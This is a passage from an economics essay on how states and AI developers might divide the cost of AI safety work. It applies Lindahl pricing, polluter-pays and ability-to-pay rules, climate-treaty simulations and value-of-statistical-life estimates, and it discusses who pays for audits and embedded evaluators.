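|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit in the voluntary outcome | 4.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 |
| Lindahl payment | 6 | 3 | 1 |
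| Net benefit at Lindahl prices | 7.82 | 3.91 | 1.30 |
| Chander-Tulkens payment | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Net benefit with Chander-Tulkens transfers | 5.42 | 5.71 | 1.90 |

Everyone does better with the Chander-Tulkens transfers than without an agreement, whereas Lindahl prices leave B and C worse off. The drawback of the transfers is that A pays 84 per cent of the bill for 60 per cent of the benefit, because B and C would contribute nothing without an agreement. Nishimura (2025), in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, shows a similar contrast between Chander-Tulkens and Lindahl in a model of pollution with rich and poor countries. The Chander-Tulkens allocation, which he treats as a ratio equilibrium, always leaves each country at least as well off as without an agreement. A version of Lindahl pricing that hands out tradable pollution rights in proportion to each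 country's willingness to pay for cleaner air does not guarantee this.

Emission cuts are also easier to share out than safeguards. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so countries can make the cuts wherever they cost least. The safeguard work for B's developer has to happen at that developer, whatever it costs there, though the transfers can change who pays for it.

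### What safety is worth to a firm

So far only states have paid. Developers also gain from safety, since an accident could expose them to lawsuits, drive away customers or lead a government to shut them down. The contest that Jensen and colleagues modelled gives a way to compare this gain with the public's. If a developer wins a prize worth $V$ with probability $q$, the chance of avoiding disaster is $\sigma$, and a disaster would cost the developer itself $d$, then its expected payoff before expenses is

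$$\sigma q V - (1 - \sigma)d.$$

Raising $\sigma$ by one percentage point is therefore worth one hundredth of $qV + d$ to the developer. With invented figures of 100 billion dollars for the prize, an even chance of winning, and a loss of 50 billion from a disaster, that is 1 billion dollars. If the same disaster would cost everyone else 1,000 billion, the point is worth 10 billion to them. The company would turn down a safeguard that added this point for 3 billion, although it would be worth far more than that to the world.

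A company's valuation of its own safeguard can even be negative. Suppose the safeguard costs no money but delays the company's next model, which cuts its chance of winning by two percentage points. If $\sigma$ is about 0.95, the delay costs it 1.9 billion dollars in expected prize money, more than the billion it gains from the extra safety. If every competitor accepted the same delay, nobody's chance of winning would change, and the company might support the rule. So a firm can, without inconsistency, resist a safeguard for itself and ask for it across the industry.

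A Lindahl equilibrium would pay a firm with a negative valuation, as it paid state D earlier. The next section covers the moral question of whether those who create a risk should instead pay to reduce it. Applying Lindahl's idea to burdens also raises a technical concern. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) studied groups that must choose among options that all do harm, with no money to compensate anyone. One of their examples is a regulator that spreads compliance costs across industries. They found that, outside some special cases, Lindahl equilibria can treat members of the group quite unfairly, which does not happen when the options bring benefits.

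### Whether firms belong in the calculation

Adding a firm's valuation to those of the states can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a developer F values the joint research programme at $2 \ln G$, and its owners all live in A. If F joins as a fourth actor, the valuations add up to $12 \ln G$ and the programme grows from 10 to 12 billion dollars. But if A's valuation of $6 \ln G$ already includes what its citizens would lose as shareholders, the true total is still $10 \ln G$, and the extra 2 billion buys only about 1.8 billion of benefit. If A's valuation counts only deaths and property damage, F's losses should be added.

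A careful estimate of a firm's losses from an accident would count anything destroyed once and leave out payments from one party to another, which would exclude most of what the firm fears. Any damages a developer pays go to the victims, whose governments already include the harm in their valuations. When customers leave a disgraced company for its rival, the rival gains much of what the company loses. A shutdown does destroy something if nobody else can provide the service.

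It therefore makes sense to treat the people behind a firm as the beneficiaries and the firm as a place where costs fall. A state can still fund its Lindahl share by taxing developers, but the cost then reaches people through the firms' prices, profits and wages, and some of those people live in other states. If A made its developer pay the full 4 billion for its safeguard, and the developer recovered the money from customers, 30 per cent of whom lived in B, then B's residents would pay 1.2 billion on top of B's own share, which negotiators would miss if they looked only at government budgets.

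Firms may still need to take part in the negotiations because they know what safeguards cost and can refuse to cooperate. This gives them bargaining power but doesn't add to the value of safety.

### Who pays for audits and evaluators now

Existing arrangements put much of the cost on developers. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers presumably pay the auditors and may pass part of the cost on to customers around the world.

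Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Six days after the essay, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do this work and that each company expected to invest at least a billion dollars in it over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. In the long run it wants "pooled or government sources" to pay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

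Anthropic is thus paying for something whose benefits go mostly to others, which looks generous in Lindahl terms. But Anthropic is also the company being evaluated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company and accept no payment that depends on what they find. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the first condition.

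Donors pay for much of the rest. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On its website, METR lists foundations, individual donors, Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office among its funding sources. It takes no funding from AI companies, but they contribute in kind through large amounts of free computing credit. METR raised about 71 million dollars in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. These donors resemble A in the voluntary outcome.

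Evaluation groups that are separate from AI companies still face doubts about their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of these groups share staff, board members and donors, and that much of their money comes from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He also thinks they have close ties to industry. His objection suggests that a few donors can shape which risks evaluators look for, though it doesn't show that any finding is wrong.

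On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Whoever pays, an evaluation informs the public only if the evaluators can publish it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. A private report still benefits the public if it leads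 a company to fix a fault, but other developers cannot learn from it and governments cannot check it.

None of these arrangements covers the cost of slowing down, which Amodei called on companies to do in his essay. A developer that pauses alone loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while everyone benefits from the reduced risk. If all developers paused together, they would keep their relative positions, but their owners and customers would still lose from the delay.

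Pooled funding of the kind Anthropic prefers would be closer to Lindahl pricing, at least for evaluations. The billion dollars that Anthropic expects to invest comes to 200 million a year. At the invented shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, A would pay 120 million of that, B 60 million and C 20 million, whatever the evaluators concluded. The developer would no longer pay its own evaluators, but if it were in A, the largest contributor to the pool would be a government with its own reasons to want a favourable report.

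## Whether paying in proportion to benefit is fair

In a pooled fund for evaluators, A would pay 60 per cent of the bill because the last dollar spent on safety is worth 60 cents to it. A may value safety that highly because it is rich, because its hospitals run on old software that criminals could use AI to break into, or because its officials believe the more alarming forecasts. Lindahl pricing gives A the same share in each case, but whether that share is fair may depend on the reason.

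### From fairness to Lindahl prices

Economists usually defend Lindahl prices by comparing them with market prices, at which buyers also pay what the last unit is worth to them. In *Justifying the Lindahl Solution as an Outcome of Fair Cooperation*, Buchholz and Peters (2005) found this comparison artificial and looked for simple fairness conditions that lead to the same payments.

They assume from the start that every actor pays something and that nobody has to give up everything it has. This already excludes the voluntary outcome, in which B and C pay nothing. Let $g_i$ be actor $i$'s payment for a programme of size $G$, with each unit costing one dollar. The benefit principle, in its classical form, says that an actor should pay for the whole programme at a price equal to what the last unit is worth to it:

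$$g_i = \text{MWP}_i(G) \times G.$$

The last dollar of the $10 billion programme is worth 30 cents to B, so B should pay 30 cents for every dollar of it, or $3 billion.

The proportional contributions condition requires each actor to pay in proportion to its marginal willingness to pay, so an actor that values the last unit twice as much as another pays twice as much.

Equal sacrifice is an old idea in the theory of taxation, where it meant that a tax should cost everyone the same amount of satisfaction. Applying it requires a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists think impossible. Buchholz and Peters avoid the comparison by converting each payment into units of the public good. They divide it by the actor's marginal willingness to pay and require

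$$\frac{g_i}{\text{MWP}_i(G)}$$

to be the same for everyone. At Lindahl prices, A's sacrifice is 6 billion divided by 0.6, B's is 3 billion divided by 0.3 and C's is 1 billion divided by 0.1, so each comes to ten units. If the three split the bill equally, A's sacrifice would be 5.6 units, B's 11.1 and C's 33.3.

Buchholz and Peters prove that equal sacrifice, joined to efficiency, yields exactly the Lindahl outcome. Suppose that everyone's sacrifice is $k$, so that $g_i = k \times \text{MWP}_i(G)$. Adding up the payments gives

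$$\sum_i g_i = k \sum_i \text{MWP}_i(G).$$

The payments have to cover the cost, so the left side equals $G$. Efficiency requires the Samuelson condition, so the sum on the right equals 1. Therefore $k = G$, and each actor pays $\text{MWP}_i(G) \times G$, which is its Lindahl payment. Proportional contributions gives the same payments, since it is the equal-sacrifice condition rearranged. The benefit principle doesn't need efficiency as a separate premise, because the Samuelson condition follows if everyone pays $\text{MWP}_i(G) \times G$ and the payments cover the cost.

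Equal sacrifice and proportional contributions need a separate rule for choosing the size of the programme. If A, B and C paid 12, 6 and 2 billion dollars for a programme of size 20, their sacrifices would be equal, but each would be worse off than if they paid 6, 3 and 1 billion for a programme half the size.

A weaker condition is also enough, namely that no actor pays more than a ceiling of $\text{MWP}_i(G) \times G$. At the efficient size these ceilings add up to exactly the cost, so if no actor pays more than its ceiling, each must pay exactly its ceiling. An actor paying more than its ceiling would prefer a smaller programme with its own payment cut in the same proportion. C is in this position under an equal split, since at 33 cents per dollar it would choose a programme of size 3. The economist Joaquim Silvestre proposed this test, which he called voluntariness, in 1984.

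### Another way to measure a sacrifice

Buchholz and Peters convert payments at the value of the last unit, and the result depends on that choice. In *Equal Sacrifice and Fair Burden Sharing in a Public Goods Economy* (2007), they tried a measure based on the value of the whole programme, which is how much of the public good an actor would give up to get its entire payment back. For A, paying 6 billion dollars for a programme of size 10 is as good as having one of size 3.7 for free, so its sacrifice is 6.3 units. B and C make the same sacrifice at Lindahl prices, because their valuations have the same shape as A's.

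The two measures give different results for P, which wanted a basic warning service, and Q, which wanted extensive testing. At Lindahl prices, P pays 2 billion and gains 10 billion, while Q pays 8 billion and gains 2 billion. If their sacrifices must be equal on the new measure, P pays about 4.6 billion and Q about 5.4 billion. Each is then as well off as it would be with a free programme of size 4.1. The economist Hervé Moulin had proposed this solution in 1987 for other reasons.

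According to Buchholz and Peters, the new measure is more accurate because it takes account of an actor's whole valuation instead of a single point on it. Many people would also find the payments it gives P and Q fairer. But to use it, negotiators would have to know what every part of the programme is worth to each state, including the parts that nobody proposes to give up. Lindahl pricing also does not always favour the actor with less interest in the last unit, as it favours P. In Buchholz and Peters's example of two people with equal incomes, the one who cares less about the public good does worse at Lindahl prices than under Moulin's solution.

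### Whether anyone has reason for envy

Buchholz and Peters also interpret equal sacrifice as an absence of envy. In their test, an actor comparing its payment with another's adjusts the other's payment for the difference in their valuations. A pays 6 billion dollars and values the last dollar of safety at 60 cents, while C pays 1 billion and values it at 10 cents. After the adjustment, C's payment corresponds to 6 billion from A, so A does not envy C in this sense, even though it would rather pay 1 billion. If no actor envies any other in this sense, all the sacrifices are equal, and nobody can complain of being treated worse than the rest.

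This is an unusual kind of envy, since A still has the largest bill. The adjustment is convincing if A simply cares more about safety, as one homeowner on the lake may dislike mosquitoes more than her neighbours do, but less so if A values safety more because A is in more danger.

### Paying to escape a danger that others created

Suppose the homeowner who values the spray most is allergic to mosquito bites, and the mosquitoes breed in a pond that a neighbour has neglected. At Lindahl prices, she pays 14 dollars a tank. If that neighbour minds the bites least, he pays 2 dollars.

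Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose A has 20 per cent of the world's frontier computing power (the computers used to build the most capable models), B has 70 per cent and C has 10 per cent. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. If B's developers start releasing riskier models, A's $v$ might rise from 6 to 8 because A is the most exposed. The efficient programme then grows from 10 to 12 billion dollars a year, and A's payment rises from 6 to 8 billion. B still pays 3 billion, and its price per unit falls from 30 cents to 25. A therefore pays for all of the extra protection, even though B created the extra danger.

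Under the polluter pays principle, whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of reducing it, so B would pay the additional 2 billion dollars. This would also give B's developers a reason to release safer models, if the charge fell when their models became safer. Lindahl pricing gives them this reason only to the extent that B itself is at risk.

Whether protection counts as a benefit depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the world that contains B's risky models, the programme benefits A greatly. Compared with the world before B released them, it only restores some of the safety A used to have. Voyiakis (2025), in *The moral force of the benefit principle*, argues that receiving a benefit creates a duty to pay only under certain conditions, one of which is that the starting point is not objectionable. On that view, the benefit principle gives B no claim on A if B had no right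 to impose the danger. If B was entitled to build its models, A is like any other customer who has to pay for what it wants. Lindahl's method takes the existing situation as given, so it cannot settle which description is right.

Polluter pays has problems of its own. Computing power is only a rough guide to who creates the risk, because a developer with little of it may be more reckless than one with a great deal. If a criminal in country A uses a model built in B to attack a hospital in C, it is not clear that B alone is the polluter. People everywhere also benefit from using B's models, much as people in rich countries buy goods whose production pollutes the air elsewhere. Some of the programme protects against risks that no current developer created, such as flaws that AI models find in decades-old software.

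The polluter-pays principle is easier to defend when a cost is tied to a particular model. A developer can reasonably be expected to pay for preventing thefts of its own systems, just as a chemical plant pays for its own fences. In the earlier example of two developers, the principle would charge each state or its developer for its own safeguard, which is the division that B refused. B's refusal explains why A might subsidise B's safeguard, but it doesn't oblige A to do so. Research that the world would need no matter who built the models is a better candidate for sharing costs according to benefit.

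### When the poor appear to care less

A state's willingness to pay depends partly on how much money it has. Suppose C has many poor people and an average income a tenth of A's. An extra dollar matters more to a poorer person. Voyiakis cites the US Office of Management and Budget, which in 2023 judged 1.4 to be a reasonable estimate of how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. At 1.4, a dollar matters about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times as much to an average person in C as to one in A. The 10 cents that C would pay for the last dollar of safety then represents as much wellbeing as 2.50 dollars would in A, which would pay only 60 cents. C appears to value the last unit a sixth as much as A does, but it gains about four times as much wellbeing from it.

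Equal sacrifice, as Buchholz and Peters define it, does not reflect the fact that a dollar matters more in C. They measured sacrifices in units of the public good to avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's.

Low willingness to pay does at least keep C's payment low. Wicksell argued similarly against charging everyone the same amount, because the same payment is a heavier burden for people who get little out of public spending, and he thought these were mostly the lower classes. Buchholz and Peters (2005) prove that if two actors have the same preferences but different incomes, the richer one pays more under Lindahl pricing and is still better off than the poorer one afterwards. However, the richer one may pay a smaller fraction of its income.

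C's low valuation affects the efficient size of the programme as well as C's payment, because that size depends on everyone's valuations in dollars. The choice between programmes would depend on them too. If A wanted protection against attacks on banks and C wanted protection against epidemics, most of the money would go to protecting banks, even if epidemics threatened far more wellbeing. A state that doubts there is any danger also offers little, but its case needs separate treatment because it may be right.

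### Wicksell's condition

In *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, the English version of his 1896 essay, Wicksell (1958) held that a tax matched to benefit can be fair only if the distribution of income and property is already just. He described his proposal less as a new principle than as a method for achieving whatever justice is attainable. Lindahl set the same condition, and Voyiakis quotes him as calling it nonsense to speak of "a just portion of an unjust whole".

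Voyiakis illustrates the condition with an example. If justice entitles you to ten apples, you have two, and the state gives you a third, it is not obvious that you owe the state anything for it. A poor country may view a safety programme the same way if it believes that rich countries owe it much more than protection from their own technology.

The earlier example of three states with identical tastes shows how much Lindahl payments depend on the initial distribution of income. The states had incomes of 600, 300 and 100 billion dollars, and they paid 6, 3 and 1 billion for a programme of size 10. If justice required equal incomes, each state would have 333 billion and pay 3.33 billion for the same programme. C's payment would more than triple, but so would its income. Both sets of payments are Lindahl payments, and Lindahl's theory gives no reason to prefer one starting distribution to the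 other.

According to *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso 2026), Wicksell wanted to correct the starting distribution of wealth through inheritance and wealth taxes and land reform, and only then let parliament divide the cost of public services by consent. But the correction could never pass a unanimous vote, because the rich would lose from it and could veto it. Filoso thinks Wicksell never solved this problem. The economist Richard Musgrave later avoided it by splitting the government's budget. One branch would redistribute income by compulsion, according to ability to pay, and another would charge for public goods according to benefit. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel reject the benefit principle as a general theory of tax, but they accept something close to this arrangement for public goods, as long as the background distribution is just.

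Johnson (2011), in *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions*, thinks that economists who remember Wicksell mainly for his ideas about efficiency overlook how much distribution mattered to him. Distribution is especially important for AI safety because no world government exists to run Musgrave's redistribution branch. Rich states decide for themselves how much foreign aid to give.

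Separating cost-sharing from redistribution still has a practical advantage, because a state that wants safer AI can support a joint programme even if it opposes redistribution. But a poor state that accepts Lindahl shares because it expects help with its poverty elsewhere may wait a long time for that help.

### Four ways to divide the same bill

Charging by ability to pay avoids the problem of the starting point, because richer actors pay more whatever they gain. The United Nations uses a version of this for its regular budget. Every three years the General Assembly sets each member's share of the budget, starting from national income and reducing it for members with heavy debt or low income per person. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent. If states funded a programme of 10 billion dollars on this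 scale, the smallest contribution would be 100,000 dollars and no least developed country would pay more than 1 million dollars.

The 22 per cent ceiling on contributions to the UN's regular budget helps the United States, whose share of world income is larger than that. For peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their regular shares because they have special responsibility for peace and security. Governments therefore already mix principles when they share costs.

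Suppose A has 30 per cent of the three actors' combined income, B has 50 per cent and C has 20 per cent. The table shows how four rules would divide the cost of the efficient programme, with $G = 10$. The ability-to-pay rule charges each actor the same fraction of its income, which is simpler than the UN's version. The polluter-pays rule uses each actor's share of frontier computing power as a proxy for its responsibility.

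| Billions of dollars a year | A pays | B pays | C pays | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl shares | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Income shares | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Computing shares | 2 | 7 | 1 | 11.8 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 3.6 | −1.0 |

The net gains are relative to having no programme, and they add up to 13.0 in every row. C loses under equal shares, as before, and B loses slightly under computing shares.

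These two losses don't have the same moral weight. C loses because it has to pay as much as A for something it values far less. If B's computing power is the source of the danger, B's loss may be what the polluter-pays principle calls for, just as a factory that has to clean up a river it polluted may be worse off than if nobody had cleaned it. The requirement that nobody should lose is a useful guide to what states will accept, but it assumes that B is entitled to leave the danger in place if it doesn't like the terms.

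The income, computing and equal shares also leave A, B and C disagreeing about how large the programme should be. If they paid according to income whatever the programme's size, A would want a size of 20, B 6 and C 5. Under computing shares, A would want 30. This reflects a wider weakness of ability to pay. As Voyiakis points out in defence of the benefit principle, ability to pay gives no guidance on which spending is worthwhile, while the benefit principle is a test of whether each project is worth its cost to everyone who has to pay for it.

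The actors can change the payments and still keep this advantage. Suppose they divide the first 4 billion dollars in proportion to computing power, so that A pays 0.8 billion, B 2.8 billion and C 0.4 billion, and pay for everything beyond that at Lindahl prices. In total, A then pays 4.4 billion, B 4.6 billion and C 1 billion. All three still want a programme of size 10, because the prices of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 still apply to the last unit. B pays a larger share of the cost than under pure Lindahl pricing, and its net gain is 2.3 billion.

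Anich and Van Essen show that this approach works more generally. They replace each actor's single price with a price schedule, so that early units can cost more or less than later ones. These schedules can produce any efficient outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without the public good. Anich and Van Essen choose among these outcomes with a social welfare function, which is a formula for weighing one person's wellbeing against another's, and then work out the schedules that produce the chosen outcome. Lindahl pricing at the margin is therefore compatible with many views of fairness, but somebody has to choose the formula, and states disagree about which one to use.

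### Seven rules for cutting carbon emissions

Climate negotiators have argued about the same principles for decades, and economists have compared some of the possible rules using data on income, population and emissions. One simulation, based on 2014 figures, divided the world first into a rich and a poor block and then into five regions: North America, Europe with Oceania, Asia, Latin America with the Caribbean, and Africa with the Middle East. Income per person in the rich block was more than seven times that in the poor block.

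The simulation compared seven rules. It tested three approaches both with and without a market in emission permits, which lets a region pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere instead of making them at home. In the first approach, each region chose its own emission cuts without an agreement. In the second, a planner divided the cuts to maximise the world's total wellbeing but could not transfer money directly from rich to poor. The third used Lindahl shares. Under the seventh rule, the planner could redistribute income freely.

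Only the two Lindahl rules made every region better off than it was with no agreement and no permit market, whether there were two blocks or five regions. The Lindahl rule with permits was better for every region than the one without, and it came close to the ideal amount of emissions cuts while moving relatively little money between regions. The planner with no power to redistribute told the rich block to cut its emissions by 84 per cent and the poor block by 47 per cent when there were no permits, because a dollar matters less to rich people. The poor block was better off under the planner's rules than under the Lindahl rules, but the rich block was worse off under the planner's rules than with no agreement.

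When regions traded permits without an agreement, those that expected to sell set themselves very weak targets so they would have more to sell. With five regions, Latin America and Africa even chose negative targets, and the world cut its emissions by less than it did without trading.

The economists who ran the simulation concluded that each country's effort should depend on its willingness to pay, and that governments should deal with inequality separately. They pointed out that states are sovereign, so a rule based on moral principles works only to the extent that states are committed to those principles. This is a good argument about which treaties are likely to last, but a weaker one about fairness, since a state can refuse a fair arrangement.

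The Lindahl rules also did better in the simulation than in the running example, where B and C gain more by letting A pay for everything. In the simulation, the first cuts cost very little, so every region makes some even without an agreement and has less free riding to give up. Other work on Lindahl equilibria suggests that losers become less likely with more participants, though very unequal incomes can still produce them. Whether losers would sign anyway depends on incentives as much as fairness.

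The simulation tests fairness less than it seems to. It assumes that everyone cares equally about the climate and that a person's willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, so a region's willingness to pay depends only on its total income. With permits, the Lindahl shares are close to shares of world income, which makes the winning rule nearly the same as a simple version of ability to pay. Under the planner's rules, the rich paid even more.

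All regions in the model are equally exposed to climate change, so the objection that Lindahl pricing charges the victims does not arise. The economists recognised that it would with more realistic data. Bangladesh, the Netherlands and the Pacific islands would pay more because rising seas threaten them. Canada and Russia, which might gain farmland from some warming, could ask for compensation for helping to prevent it.

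## Estimating what AI safety is worth to each state

The climate simulation required no interviews with governments because it assumes that willingness to pay rises in step with income. An organiser calculating Lindahl shares for AI safety would need a similarly indirect method, because a state that knows its answer will set its price has a reason to understate its valuation. The organiser could estimate each state's valuation from facts that outsiders can check, such as its population, income and past spending.

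### The price of a small cut in the risk of death

The worst AI scenarios are bad mainly because people die in them, and governments already assign a monetary value to preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they assess safety policies.

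The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this $10 million figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If advanced AI carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, removing that chance is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to an average American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, because the $10 million covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. If the danger comes once in the next ten or twenty years, spreading the payment over that period makes it 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

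What people would pay to be rid of a risk is not yet what they should spend on it, because the money may not remove much of it. In Jones's model, one decision-maker stands for the whole population and divides income $y$ between consumption $c$ and safety spending $x$ for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as spending rises. The survivors live out the rest of their lives, which are worth $V$ to them. The decision-maker chooses $x$ to maximise

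$$u(c) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V, \quad \text{where } c + x = y.$$

Here $u$ is satisfaction from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of income that goes to safety, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and $\tilde{V}$ is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. For an average American $\tilde{V}$ is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right side is 1.8 per cent, so spending a little under 2 per cent of GDP on safety would be worthwhile.

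### How much depends on what the money buys

To refine this rough figure, Jones modelled how spending lowers the risk. He assumed that the risk is 1 per cent without any spending, that unlimited spending could halve it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then changed one assumption at a time.

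| Assumption | Best spending (per cent of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk without spending is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 per cent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| People also care about one future generation as large as their own | 29.5 |

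Spending falls if money is much less effective than in the baseline, because the benefit isn't worth the sacrifice, and also if money is much more effective, because less is needed.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in 33 per cent. In the model, spending nothing is best when the baseline risk is small, such as 0.1 per cent, or when money does little to reduce it.

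The weak point is the effect of money on risk, which Jones assumed rather than estimated. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of evaluations or alignment research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In the random runs, he drew the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates uniformly from 0 to 99 per cent. That is a fair way to express ignorance, but the 8.1 per cent average therefore depends largely on the ranges he picked. He also models the population as acting together, so nobody free rides.

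### From one country to several

The uncertainty about what money buys matters less for dividing a bill than for setting its size. Suppose that several countries agree on the risk, and that it threatens everyone in the world equally. One more dollar spent on a joint programme of size $G$ then lowers every person's chance of death by the same tiny amount, $|\delta'(G)|$. If country $i$ has $N_i$ people and values a statistical life at $\text{VSL}_i$, that dollar is worth

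$$\text{MWP}_i = |\delta'(G)| \times N_i \times \text{VSL}_i$$

to it. The country's Lindahl share is its own figure divided by the sum of everyone's, so $|\delta'(G)|$ cancels:

$$\frac{p_i}{c} = \frac{N_i \times \text{VSL}_i}{\sum_j N_j \times \text{VSL}_j}.$$

Negotiators who accepted the assumption of equal risk could therefore agree on shares while knowing almost nothing about how well the programme would work.

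Estimating what AI safety is worth to each state requires a value of a statistical life (VSL) for each country, and many countries have little evidence on it. Analysts usually start from a rich country's figure and scale it by income. The income elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If it is 1, a country with a tenth of America's income per person has a tenth of its VSL. Population times VSL, $N_i \times \text{VSL}_i$, is then proportional to population times income per person, which is GDP, so the Lindahl shares equal the shares of GDP and every country pays the same fraction of its income.

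The two principles disagree at other elasticities. Take two invented countries. R has 300 million people with an income of $90,000 each, and S has 1,400 million people with an income of $3,000 each. R values a statistical life at $10 million. The table shows how R and S would split the cost of a joint programme, which is $10 billion a year.

| Income elasticity | Value of a statistical life in S | R's share | S's share | Payment per person in R | Payment per person in S |
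|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,830,000 | 54% | 46% | $18.00 | $3.29 |
| 1 | $333,000 | 87% | 13% | $28.80 | $0.96 |
| 1.5 | $61,000 | 97% | 3% | $32.40 | $0.20 |

At an elasticity of 1, both countries pay about 0.03 per cent of their incomes. At 0.5, people in S pay more than five times the share of income that people in R pay, and at 1.5 the reverse is true. The choice of elasticity would move billions of dollars. It also puts S's negotiators in an awkward position, because they would get the smallest bill by arguing that the life of one of their citizens is worth $61,000.

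The value of a statistical life may also depend on age. Jones's figure is for an American of about 40 with about 40 years left to live. If people in S are younger and have 50 years left on average, and a life is worth more when more years remain, S's value of a statistical life might be a quarter higher. At an elasticity of 1, its share would then rise from 13 to 16 per cent.

Jones's formula for satisfaction cannot supply the missing values for poor countries. He chose its constants so that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. With those constants, if consumption stays level, a year of life has a negative value for anyone who consumes less than about a sixth of the American average, which includes people in S. Jones never used the formula for poor countries, but the result shows that an estimate for one country can be far off for another.

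With one agreed risk and an elasticity of 1, A, B and C in the running example would have Lindahl shares equal to their income shares of 30, 50 and 20 per cent. Their valuations instead imply shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Relative to its income, A values the last dollar of safety more than three times as highly as B does. Income alone can't explain this, so A must be more exposed to the danger, care more about future generations or expect a larger risk. An estimate based on GDP would miss these differences.

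### When the implied payment exceeds a year's income

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from the sums people pay to reduce small risks, which they can easily spare. Multiplying this value by a risk of 1 per cent gives $100,000, or about 1.8 years of an average American's consumption. The average American could not pay that out of one year's income, and each further dollar would be harder to give up than the last as money for food and rent ran short.

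Jones's formula allows for this. Suppose an American had to pay the whole amount in one year, and let $w$ be the largest fraction of that year's consumption that she would give up to remove the risk. The satisfaction she loses must equal what she gains in expected life:

$$\frac{1}{1-w} - 1 = 0.01 \times 180 = 1.8,$$

which gives $w = 0.64$. She would pay about $36,000, not $100,000. If she could spread the payment over ten years, she would give up about 15 per cent of each year's consumption, which adds up to 1.5 years' worth and is much closer to the simple multiplication.

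Lindahl shares depend only on the value of the last dollar, so the simple method is reasonable for a programme that costs a tiny fraction of income. It becomes doubtful for one as large as Jones's baseline. Under his formula, the value of a statistical life would fall by almost 30 per cent after people had given up 15.8 per cent of their consumption. Charging both countries the same fraction of GDP also assumes that their sacrifices are similar, which is least plausible when the programme is large. People in S, who were already poor, might cut back on food to pay a percentage that people in R could cover by cancelling holidays.

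The method also assumes that people would pay the same amount for a given reduction in their risk of death, whether the threat is a shared catastrophe or a car crash. Many would pay more to prevent a catastrophe that would also kill their children and end their country, and some might pay less because they find the danger hard to imagine.

### What NATO's members gained and what they paid

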